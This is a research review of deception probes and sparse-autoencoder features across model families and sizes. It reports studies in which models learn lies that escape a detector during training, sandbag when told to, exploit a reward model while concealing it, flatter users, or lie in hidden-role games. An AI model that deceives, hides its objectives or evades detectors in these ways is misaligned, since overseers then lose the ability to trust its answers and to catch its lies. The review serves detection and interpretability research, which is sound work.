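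The process starts with pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Answers that the detector flags go to a careful reviewer who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheaper reviewer who tends to prefer lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated both reviewers. The reviewers' preferences train a second model to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The researchers count how many of the language model's new answers are deceptive and escape the detector.

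The researchers set the detector's threshold to catch 99% of lies in the training data for every model, so a higher catch rate during training cannot explain the fall from 34% to 14%. They looked for other causes with a regression on how strongly the scoring model preferred undetected lies and how often the language model gave undetected deceptive answers before the final stage of training. The effects of these two factors did not differ significantly in 12 of 14 sets of experiments.

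Larger models were also less deceptive before any of this training. A language-model judge labelled about 80% of the smallest models' answers deceptive, compared with fewer than 20% for the largest. Some of these answers were probably mistakes rather than deception, because small models often make up details and the judge was told to look for attempts to make the reader believe something the context does not support. The fall in undetected deception therefore reflects how larger models behave at least as much as how well probes work on them. The trend was also robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and the result for the 405-billion-parameter model comes from a single training run.

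### Why a small Gemma can score far above a small Qwen

Size made a much larger difference in an earlier experiment, *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers cut multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics and nutrition to two options each, then had a model write a short persuasive argument for one of them. An argument counted as deceptive if it defended the wrong option. A linear probe on the argument's last token performed at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy for those with 7 billion or more. Its accuracy exceeded 90% for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

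The figure for reasoning models comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. The study's only other reasoning model had 1.5 billion, and no model that small reached 70%. The abstract mentions both Llama and Qwen, but all six models listed in the methods section derive from Qwen2.5. Four are ordinary chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the two reasoning models are versions that DeepSeek trained further. The experiment therefore shows an effect of size in one family, but not whether the effect holds in others.

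Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found no effect of parameter count on probe performance in Google's Gemma 3 series. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt asking for honesty and once with a prompt asking for a deliberately false answer. Probes on the last token had AUROCs of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000 for the models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Probes therefore performed almost perfectly on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma but at chance on a larger Qwen model.

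The most likely explanation is that the two tasks require different information. In Kumar's data, a probe can separate the replies by their instructions alone. Kumar tested this with the replies in which the model failed to lie. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies contained the right answer. The probe flagged these about as reliably as the real lies, with an AUROC of 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones on the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 on the largest. Kumar concludes that the probe detects that the model is working under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it goes on to lie.

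The check for successful lies was crude, since it counted a reply as a successful lie whenever the expected answer was missing. For example, a reply correctly stating that the musical *South Pacific* takes place during World War II passed as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". A model that could not answer correctly could also pass, which may partly explain why the smallest Gemma had the highest share of successful lies, at 71%. But these errors mostly affect the successful lies. The failed lies do contain the expected answer, and the probe still flagged them.

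In the experiment by Boxo and colleagues, the prompts for the two kinds of argument differ only in the option to defend. The probe therefore needs information about whether that option is wrong, which the activations can contain only if the model has some idea of the right answer. The researchers filtered the questions by how much factual recall they required and how persuasive the wrong options could be, but these filters did not test whether each model knew the answer. The smallest models probably did not know many of the answers. They also followed the instructions less well. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gave responses that counted as deceptive 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

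DolusChat prompts contain the relevant fact, so the model only has to compare the answer with text it has just processed. Even the smallest Qwen3 scored above 0.98 on this dataset. This suggests that size matters most when detection depends on stored knowledge or, as with the agents in *Telling FIBS*, on keeping track of a long series of actions. None of these studies set out to test that explanation, and the small Qwen models come from different generations, so their results may differ for reasons other than size.

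*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, far more than to the choice of layer or training data. A study's prompts can therefore affect its results more than model size does.

Kumar also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words of each reply. The probe's AUROC was already nearly perfect on the smallest model, but its advantage grew from 0.442 there to 0.522 on the largest model because the word classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.56 to 0.48. Kumar takes the growing advantage as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text, but both of the word classifier's scores are close to chance.

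### Reliability on unfamiliar data

Kumar tested whether the probes still worked when a model answered in an unusual style. The system prompt again asked for an honest or a false answer, but also told the model to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, Shakespeare or a five-year-old. None of these styles appeared in the probes' training data. The table gives the results, along with those from two other tests of the same models.

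| | Gemma 3 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the original probe | 8 of 26 | 33 of 34 | 23 of 48 | 27 of 62 |
| AUROC on ordinary replies | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Mean over eight unfamiliar styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Same eight styles, probe without styled training data in a second experiment | not tested | 0.91 | not tested | 0.92 |
| Four unfamiliar styles after training on four others | not tested | 0.979 | not tested | 0.983 |
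| Mean over other deception datasets | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

In the first style test, the probe did best on the 4-billion-parameter model and fell to chance on the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the small differences in wording that the probe had learned to use. Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Mean AUROC was about 0.98 on both models tested. Kumar concludes that narrow training data, rather than size as such, caused the collapse.

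The choice of layer may be an even simpler explanation for most of the collapse. In the second experiment, a probe trained without any styled replies scored about 0.92 on the eight styles on the largest model, up from 0.485 in the first. Kumar attributes the difference to the layer, which changed from 27 to 34. The probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also improved, from 0.759 to 0.91, and the new layer on the largest model can't explain that. In the second experiment, the two models' probes were about equally robust even without varied training data. The first set of scores is therefore weak evidence that probes become more fragile as models grow.

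The cross-dataset results show no clear trend with model size either. Kumar trained probes on the factual questions, on role-play that required a character to deceive, and on replies that contradicted the model's estimated belief, then tested each probe on the other two datasets. The average over the six pairings rises slightly up to 12 billion parameters and only then falls, to 0.42, which only partly fits Kumar's view that the three kinds of deception become more distinct in larger models. A summary later in the paper also gives averages of 0.711 and 0.602 for the two largest models. These should match the full results, which give 0.58 and 0.42.

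Scores for individual pairings vary even more. The probe trained on factual questions scored 0.217, 0.215, 0.753 and 0.147 on the belief dataset on the four models, from smallest to largest, so it ranked the replies backwards on three models and fairly well on the other. Such a probe may be responding to an incidental difference between the datasets that changes direction from model to model.

Kumar also retrained the probes at the layer that worked best on the test dataset. This slightly lowered the average for both models tested, by 0.048 and 0.028, so Kumar rules out badly matched layers as the main cause of poor transfer. That conclusion may be too strong, because Kumar tried only one alternative and another layer might transfer better. The style tests show that layers with nearly equal scores on familiar data can perform very differently elsewhere.

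Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, a benchmark of lies under pressure, and tested them on DolusChat. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the detectors for Qwen models wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. The Llama detectors flagged considerably fewer, although they also raised more false alarms than detectors trained on DolusChat itself. With the threshold set to catch 99% of lies, even the detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama flagged about half of the truthful answers.

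At least part of Qwen's high false-alarm rate may come from a procedure that suits Llama better, rather than from a fixed difference between the families. In these experiments, the researchers added a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and took the activations there. In a separate comparison, this addition improved the Llama detectors on some datasets, most of all on simple true and false facts, but made the Qwen detectors worse. The problem was not visible on familiar data, where the two families' detectors scored nearly the same.

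Training a detector on answers from one source and testing it on answers from another caused similar problems at both Llama sizes tested. When set to catch most lies, a detector trained on ready-made answers flagged over half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. The same mismatch gave the highest false-alarm rates on the 70-billion-parameter model too.

Lies that the models told without being instructed to were even harder to detect. These spontaneous lies made up 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The researchers paired each lie with a truthful answer to the same question. For instructed lies, the detector gave the lie the higher score in 90–100% of pairs. For spontaneous lies, a detector trained on the model's own answers did so in 61% of pairs on the smaller model and 72% on the larger, while a detector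 trained on the ready-made answers stayed near chance (54% and 53%). At the threshold used in practice, the detector caught only 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

These low rates do not necessarily mean that the detector misses obvious lies, because many of the spontaneous lies mislead through omission or emphasis, and some reveal the damaging fact almost as openly as the truthful answer. In one example, a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe. The truthful and deceptive answers both admit, in nearly the same words, that explosives got through the inspection, and the detector scores them within 0.01 of each other. This test provides little evidence that size alone will make spontaneous deception detectable, but it contains too few clear lies to rule that out.

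### Which depth works best

Boxo and colleagues found that, on their task, probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers, consistently peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and declined slightly towards the end. If this held generally, researchers could probe at the same relative depth in a model of any size.

Kumar's results neither confirm nor contradict the rule. The median estimate of the best depth was 50% for the smallest Gemma, then 18%, 65% and 42% as size increased. The 95% intervals all include the region around two-thirds, but also most of the rest of the network. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the interval runs from 3% to 94%.

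The intervals are wide because probes at nearly every layer work well on the factual questions. AUROC passes 0.98 within the first fifth of each network and stays above 0.996 after the first 30%. The differences between layers are so small that a few test examples can determine which one scores highest. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when selecting the main probes because early layers may simply reflect the system prompt. Boxo and colleagues used a harder task, which gives a clearer peak, but their evidence for a two-thirds rule comes from that one task and six related models.

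Other researchers avoid looking for a single best layer. The detectors tested on DolusChat all use the middle layer, which worked at every size on familiar data. The probes in *Telling FIBS* use six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports that the best layer varies with both the model and the kind of deception. In its tests, combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on an insider-trading dataset and by 78% on the Harm-Pressure Knowledge dataset. Both gains are much larger than the 5% the paper associates with a tenfold increase in model size. Researchers who compare model sizes using one layer per model can therefore easily mistake an effect of the layer for an effect of size.

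## Whether sparse-autoencoder features for deception recur across models

When researchers refit a probe on a second model, they start from labelled lies, so the two probes at least have the same task. They train sparse autoencoders without labels, however, and usually have another language model name the features afterwards. To claim that a deception feature recurs, they must first find which of the many thousands of features in the second model's autoencoder corresponds to it.

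Matching features is hard even within a single model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn mostly different features, even when only the random seed differs. If a deception feature from a Llama SAE has no match in a Qwen SAE, the models may differ, or the second SAE may have divided up the activations differently. Researchers can separate these explanations only by retraining the SAE several times on the same model.

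An SAE's dictionary, like a probe, depends on its model's coordinates. The informal post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a test on nine copies of the small model Pythia-70M, trained from different random seeds. Applying one copy's SAE to another copy's activations gave a negative reconstruction score, meaning it reconstructed them less accurately than guessing the average activation every time. The post argues that the copies learn the same features, but in spaces rotated relative to one another.

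Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature that responds to text about lying may not be involved when the model itself lies. Two features in different models can therefore share a label but do different things.

### Labelled features in a lying game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which the leader of one team wins by staying hidden. The model reads an invented transcript of the game so far, in which it leads the Fascist team, and must answer players who demand to know its side. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon a lie.

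All 38 models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Claude, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, lied at least once in the game. Six models also played a version with teams of snails and slugs, and all six lied there too. The game assigns a role that rewards lying, so this is instructed deception. Each model had only 2 to 30 trials, which is too few to estimate well how often it lies.

Lying occurred in every model family tested, but the evidence about features covers far fewer models, from only two families. DeLeeuw and colleagues used GemmaScope, Google's public collection of SAEs, for Gemma 2, and SAEs from the company Goodfire for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

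In Gemma, the features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the researchers steered with over 100 features whose labels related to deception, turning them down as far as the tool allowed and also turning some up. The model still lied, claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Turning down features about bananas could stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool worked for at least some topics.

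These results show that the labels are a poor guide to which features matter when a model lies. The dictionaries may still contain the relevant information, since the researchers chose features by label and steered them within a limited range. *Among us* reports AUROCs above 0.95 for linear probes trained on instructions to act as a dishonest model and tested on models playing another game of hidden roles. Lies told in such games can therefore be detectable in a model's activations, although the two studies used different games and detectors.

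Other attempts to steer Llama with labelled features had mixed results. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, researchers told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to underperform and then steered it with 15 features, of which five related to sandbagging, five to general expertise and five to neither. Steering recovered up to about 25% of the hidden capability, but the relevant features worked only slightly better than the unrelated ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also reports that steering with evaluation-related features partly uncovered sandbagging. Part of the recovery may come from disrupting the model's ability to follow the instruction to underperform, which many unrelated features could do.

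These Llama experiments are now difficult to repeat exactly. Goodfire deprecated its demonstration interface and API in February 2026, according to a note on its *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

### What the insider-trading activations separated

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or did neither. They then compared the average strength of every SAE feature in responses where the model made the trade with its average strength in the refusals. Plots of the activations showed separate clusters for both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models.

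This is weaker evidence about deception than it appears, because the groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied about trading. The features that differed most in the smaller model concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these features in any response that places an order, honest or not. The researchers also relied on plots instead of measuring how well a detector would classify new responses.

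The comparison between labelled and unlabelled features is also confounded, because the researchers tested the labelled ones mainly on the game and the unlabelled ones on insider trading. A direct test would compare both kinds of features on the same lies.

### 348 dictionaries on nine small models

DeLeeuw's 2026 follow-up used a better design for collecting lies. DeLeeuw published its 348 SAEs, which cover nine small models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name Solshine. *nanochat-d32 Deception Behavioral SAEs* covers a model with 1.88 billion parameters, and *SmolLM2-135M Deception Behavioral SAEs* covers one of the two smallest models in the set.

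DeLeeuw ran the same ambiguous prompt many times at a temperature of 1, so that the model sampled each token according to its predicted probabilities. Most studies use one prompt to get honest replies and another to get lies. In one of DeLeeuw's scenarios, the model has found an accounting error and could either disclose or conceal it. Some completions were honest and others deceptive, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them. DeLeeuw recorded the model's activations as it wrote, then fitted linear probes to those activations and further probes to the SAE features computed from them.

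| | nanochat-d32 | SmolLM2-135M |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.88 billion | 135 million |
| Deceptive / honest completions | 650 / 677 | 96 / 85 |
| Best probe on raw activations, balanced accuracy | 86.9% (layer 12 of 32) | about 69% (layer 4 of 30) |
| Best probe on SAE features | 84.5% (layer 12) | 67.2% (layer 21) |
| SAEs that beat the raw activations | 2 of 57 | 24 of 54 |

On nanochat-d32, SAEs nearly always made detection worse. On SmolLM2 they helped almost half the time, and according to the model card, they frequently helped on every model in the series below 1.3 billion parameters. DeLeeuw attributes the SmolLM2 gain to a concentrated signal, which would fit the idea that small models represent deception more compactly.

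However, the last row of the table compares each SAE with the raw activations at its own layer. SmolLM2's best SAE improved on a raw probe that scored 52.9%, close to chance, but did no better than the raw probe at layer 4. An SAE can thus help at a badly chosen layer without improving on the best detector available.

The sampling method removes one major weakness of earlier experiments, since a probe can't use the prompt to separate two completions that share it. But DeLeeuw pooled completions from nine prompts. If some prompts produced more deception than others, a probe could still score above chance by detecting the scenario.

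Three of the nine prompts also have labels that do not measure lying. They assign the model a secret identity, such as a werewolf, and label a completion honest if it repeats that identity and deceptive if it drifts from it. A model that lost track of the story could therefore count as deceptive. DeLeeuw writes in the model cards that this affects every combined result and advises against using the SAEs alone to detect deception. The problem is worse for SmolLM2, whose completions were often too incoherent to classify. Nanochat-d32 is a base model, with no training to follow instructions or act as an assistant, and DeLeeuw (2026) states in *nanochat-d32 Deception SAE Batch (2026-04-08)* that it is not being strategically deceptive.

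### Dictionaries that were not sparse

Many of the dictionaries behind the nanochat-d32 results were not sparse. This is a problem for DeLeeuw's interpretation that deception is spread across many features, so that a sparse dictionary loses part of it. A JumpReLU dictionary is supposed to learn a threshold for each feature and set weaker values to zero, but an error in the training code kept the thresholds at zero. In one JumpReLU dictionary for layer 12 of nanochat-d32, an average of 2,461 of the 8,192 features were active at once.

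The TopK design avoids this error by keeping only the 64 strongest features. But the three TopK dictionaries at layer 12 used only 69 to 73 of their 8,192 features in total, so nearly the same 64 were active every time. Probes on these dictionaries scored below 70%. DeLeeuw had trained them on activations from at most 1,327 completions, while researchers usually train SAEs on many millions of tokens. These SAEs may have hurt detection because their training failed, in which case the low scores would be weak evidence about how the model encodes deception.

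DeLeeuw corrected the threshold error in April 2026 and trained 18 new dictionaries on two other models in the series, nanochat-d20 and TinyLlama. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the corrected dictionaries trained only on honest completions still outperformed TopK. This supports one of the earlier findings but does not show whether corrected SAEs would beat raw activations on nanochat-d32 or SmolLM2.

No single feature on nanochat-d32 clearly separated deceptive from honest completions. The strongest had a Cohen's d of 0.58, meaning that its average values on the two groups differed by 0.58 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped heavily. Steering had no detectable effect in three experiments.

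Features separate the groups far better when the prompts differ than when they match. In *V4 Sandbagging SAEs* (2026), DeLeeuw told models to answer trivia questions either correctly or wrongly on purpose, and one feature in Llama had a Cohen's d of 9.76. In *gemma4_e2b_it_v4input_topk_k32_L17_bnb4bit*, the model card for a Gemma 4 dictionary, the best feature reached a d of 7.1 between neutral prompts and prompts that asked for lies. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap between results with differing and matching prompts is large enough to suggest that the strongest "deception features" in such experiments mostly respond to the instruction.

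DeLeeuw also tried to undo sandbagging by swapping the SAE features' values. Shuffling the labels used to prepare the swap changed the effect by less than 0.15 percentage points at all nine combinations of model and layer, across Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama. The experiment therefore found nothing specific to sandbagging in any of these models.

Switching off five attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B worked better, raising accuracy under sandbagging by 13.7 percentage points. Only 7.7 points of this gain were specific to sandbagging, because switching off the same heads also raised accuracy under the normal instruction. In TinyLlama and two Pythia models, the sandbagging-specific gain was about zero or negative. The series' closest candidate for a sandbagging mechanism therefore appeared in only one of the four models checked.

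Copying features directly between models failed as well. The Gemma 4 card cites near-chance accuracy for deception dictionaries moved between Llama, TinyLlama and Qwen models whose activations all have 2,048 dimensions. Nobody had aligned the models' coordinates first, so near-chance accuracy would be expected even if the models had the same features.

### Choosing features by what they do

Choosing features by their effect on the model is safer than choosing them by label. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, chose features by effect in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is like an SAE, but its sparse features approximate the computation in part of a layer instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers.

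The system prompt gave the model a secret word and said that it had to stay hidden, and a user then asked for it. Lim and colleagues started from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the connections from them towards the output, and kept features that flipped the response when steered. This gave 112 features. They then steered the ten that occurred most often, changing each feature's strength x to

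x + 5x = 6x or x − 5x = −4x

Pushing the ten features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret. Pushing them up made it hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. The second effect is the opposite of what would happen if the features simply controlled deception. Changes this strong may disturb the response in ways unrelated to concealment.

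Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", had the most connections to the others. Suppressing only these two made the model reveal the secret every time, compared with an average of 45.8% for pairs of other features from the top ten. The pair seems to matter for this task, even though the researchers chose all the features partly by their steering effects on the same kind of prompt.

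This study counts a model as deceptive whenever it withholds a word it was told to keep secret, so an open refusal would count even though it misleads nobody. The feature in this study may still be related to one in *The Secret Agenda*, where a secrecy feature was the only one reliably active in Gemma. However, both prompts are about something hidden, so the two features may simply respond to that topic. Nobody has tested whether they are active on the same texts or have the same effects.

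Another group looked for features that OpenAI researchers had found in GPT-4o. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team traced this partly to "misaligned persona" features. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the first step was to find the features whose activity changed most after the harmful fine-tuning.

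*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports a partial replication in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained a dictionary of 131,072 features on 500 million activations, then fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They found the 200 features most closely aligned with the change in each model's average activation, then picked ten per model by reading example texts, checking labels and measuring steering effects. Removing those ten features substantially reduced misaligned answers in both models.

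The two lists overlap only loosely in theme. Llama's has features for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, deception and hidden influence, and scams. Qwen's has features for fictional villains, cruelty and two kinds of sarcasm, and none of its ten labels mentions deception. A person selected the features on both lists, so Qwen may well have a deception feature outside its top ten. The Llama features also became more active in a version of the model fine-tuned on good data, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that part of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

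This experiment provides some of the best evidence that a mechanism found with SAEs recurs across model families, because removing features had a similar effect in both open models. But the mechanism is a broad tendency to play a bad character. The experiment did not test whether the features distinguish a lie from an honest answer, or whether any feature in Llama matches one in Qwen.

### Concealment features that change during training

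A model trained to hide something offers a more direct test. As practice material for audits, an earlier team had trained a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal that it does so. That team had also found one feature linked to the exploitation. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares responses in which this model hides its objective with ones in which it admits it, and identifies 43 features that distinguish them.

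With a large dictionary, some features will differ between any two groups of responses, and a denial uses different words from a confession. The 43 features may therefore reflect differences in wording as well as concealment. They also come from a single model trained to keep one secret.

A follow-up post, *When are concealment features learned*, compares stages of that model's training. Training it to exploit the scoring system did not produce the concealment pattern by itself. After adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attempts to make it reveal its secret, different features replaced the early concealment features. A detector based on the early features might miss later concealment. If the features change this much between two stages of one model, there is little reason to expect the same set in a model from another developer.

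### Matching features across dictionaries

Early attempts matched features between separately trained sparse autoencoders. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or shared no keyword, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. They then tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in both models.

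The agreement was strong for some layers. Between the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, one alignment measure reached 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195. Groups of features about emotions or the calendar also matched well in several models.

The method has two limits that matter for deception. It requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so the main comparisons are between models from the same developer. Filtering also usually left only about 20% of the pairs, so a given feature probably has no usable match in the other model.

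Training a single dictionary for several models avoids having to match features between them. Ognev and colleagues trained *SharedSAE* on four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder, which converts activations to feature strengths, and its own decoder, which converts them back. A feature keeps the same number and label in every model but has a different direction in each. To handle different tokenizers, the method lines up runs of tokens that decode to the same words.

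Training selects the features for a piece of text using all the models' activations together. Half the time, it uses only the activations of one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available. Each model's features must also reconstruct the other models' activations, which encourages a feature to represent the same thing in every model.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When each model selected 128 features independently, an average of 59 were the same across all four. The median correlation between a feature's strengths in two models was about 0.79, 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. Training rewards this agreement, which accounts for some of it. But the researchers later attached a new model without changing the existing features, and its correlations with the original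 models were just as high.

Feature labels carried over between models better than feature effects. Only a minority of features had clear labels, but a label that clearly described a feature in one model usually described it in the others. Measures of how well labels fit the text had correlations of about 0.9 between models, but the correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns the feature's effect on the output. A feature can therefore be active on the same passages in two models but affect their outputs differently, so a shared label would not guarantee that steering a deception feature works in both.

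A looser test is whether a feature from one model has a similar meaning in another. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* used a fitted map to convert 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B. A tool that describes Gemma's activations in words then produced descriptions that were much closer to the Qwen originals than its descriptions of random directions were. This supports a rough match in meaning, but not a match with particular features in a Gemma dictionary.

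### A sycophancy vector carried from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, came closest to matching a feature relevant to honesty. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, with one direction per feature in each model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for features that can reconstruct only one model's activations. They trained this crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

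To test the shared part, they took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and tells them what they want to hear. They had found this vector without the crosscoder. They then selected the n shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it. If c₁ to cₙ are these cosine similarities and q₁ to qₙ are the same features' directions in Qwen, the translated vector is

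v = (c₁q₁ + … + cₙqₙ)/(c₁ + … + cₙ)

Adding v to Qwen's activations produced sycophantic replies much like Llama's. A combination of shared features carried over. No single feature can account for the result, since the most similar one had a cosine of only 0.38 with the original vector. Sycophancy can involve saying false things to please the user, but a flattering reply is not necessarily a lie. The experiment did not test whether the vector changes how often either model contradicts what it would otherwise say.

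The reserved part of the dictionary contained a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The researchers used a separate linear map to convert the feature into Llama's coordinates, but steering Llama with the result had almost no effect. They also found an American exceptionalism feature in Llama that had no such effect in Qwen.

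This Qwen feature is arguably closer to deception than the sycophancy vector, because it helps determine whether the model withholds an answer it could give. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes could separate censored from truthful answers in both Qwen and Kimi models. So a probing method can work on several models even when a feature that controls the behaviour in one has no direct counterpart in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes the representation, so Llama may have learned what party propaganda is without having a matching direction that produces it.

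The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five training runs of the Llama-Qwen crosscoder, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features about Taiwan or Hong Kong in only two or three. The researchers found another party-alignment feature when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built the latter from a Qwen3 model, so this is not an independent replication in a new family. Most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and even the convincing ones needed separate tests.

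### Whether anyone has matched a deception feature

None of these studies matches a feature that separates lies from honest answers in one model with a feature that does the same in another model family. The experiments on lying examine each model's dictionary separately, while the experiments on shared dictionaries use ordinary text and look for features of any kind. Researchers could now combine the two approaches by training a crosscoder on two chat models, finding a shared feature that separates the first model's lies from identically worded honest answers, and checking whether it also separates the second model's lies. They would then steer both models with that feature and repeat the procedure with several random seeds.

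For commercial models, the published evidence is about single models or stages of one model's training. Templeton and colleagues did not compare the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet with those in another model. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe how Anthropic, in its system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, used model diffing to follow how awareness of being tested emerged during training. Model diffing compares internal features between versions of a model. This comparison can reveal a change between two checkpoints of Claude, but it does not test whether GPT or Gemini models have the same feature. Outside researchers can't run that test because they don't have access to these models' activations.

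## Whether small models encode deception in fewer dimensions

In DeLeeuw's series, sparse autoencoders helped most on the smallest models, as one would expect if small models concentrate deception in a few dimensions. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 deception-related directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion, which seems to fit the same pattern. If larger models do encode deception in more dimensions, a method that relies on one direction may work in a small model but miss much of the signal in a large one.

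The claim is that lies differ from honest answers along more directions in larger models, when the kind of lie and the test data stay the same. Researchers count these directions in several ways, and the results depend on the method. The table lists four methods. Principal components are the mutually perpendicular directions in which a set of activations varies most, in decreasing order.

| Count | How to obtain it | What else affects it |
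|---|---|---|
| Erasure count | Remove one probe direction after another until a new probe fails | Width, number of examples, how the coordinates are stretched |
| Component count | Find how many principal components a probe needs to work well | Large variation that has nothing to do with lying |
| Significant components | Count the components with more variance than chance would produce | How the researchers simulate chance |
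| Feature count | Find how few SAE features a probe needs to work well | Size and training of the dictionary |

### Removing one direction at a time

Boxo and colleagues' figures are erasure counts. They used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out* to strip information such as gender from word representations. It works as follows:

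1. Fit a linear probe to the activations and call its direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h)w. This deletes the part of h that lies along w, so the old probe now gives every activation the same score.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removing gender directions from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

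Later work casts doubt on that reading. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares the 35 rounds with a much simpler edit that removes the difference between the two groups' averages and then 34 random directions. The two edits had similar effects on measures of gender bias and word similarity. Most of the 35 rounds may therefore have removed nothing specific to gender.

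There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that small models encode deception in fewer dimensions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confidence Manifold* that when a label has only two values, such as honest and deceptive, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to defeat every linear classifier. They removed such a direction for correct and incorrect answers in five models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all of them. By this standard, the number of directions is one at every model size.

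Nullspace projection takes more rounds because it removes the direction that best predicts the label, which is not always the direction whose removal makes the label hardest to predict. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) gives a linear regression example where the method is not optimal.

### How one direction can take 49 rounds

Suppose that lies differ from honest answers along exactly one direction, and let m be the difference between the two averages. A probe fitted to limited data points only roughly the same way, with a cosine of c to m. Removing the probe's direction shortens m to √(1 − c²) of its length. If every later probe has the same cosine with whatever is left, the fraction remaining after k rounds is

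(1 − c²)^(k/2)

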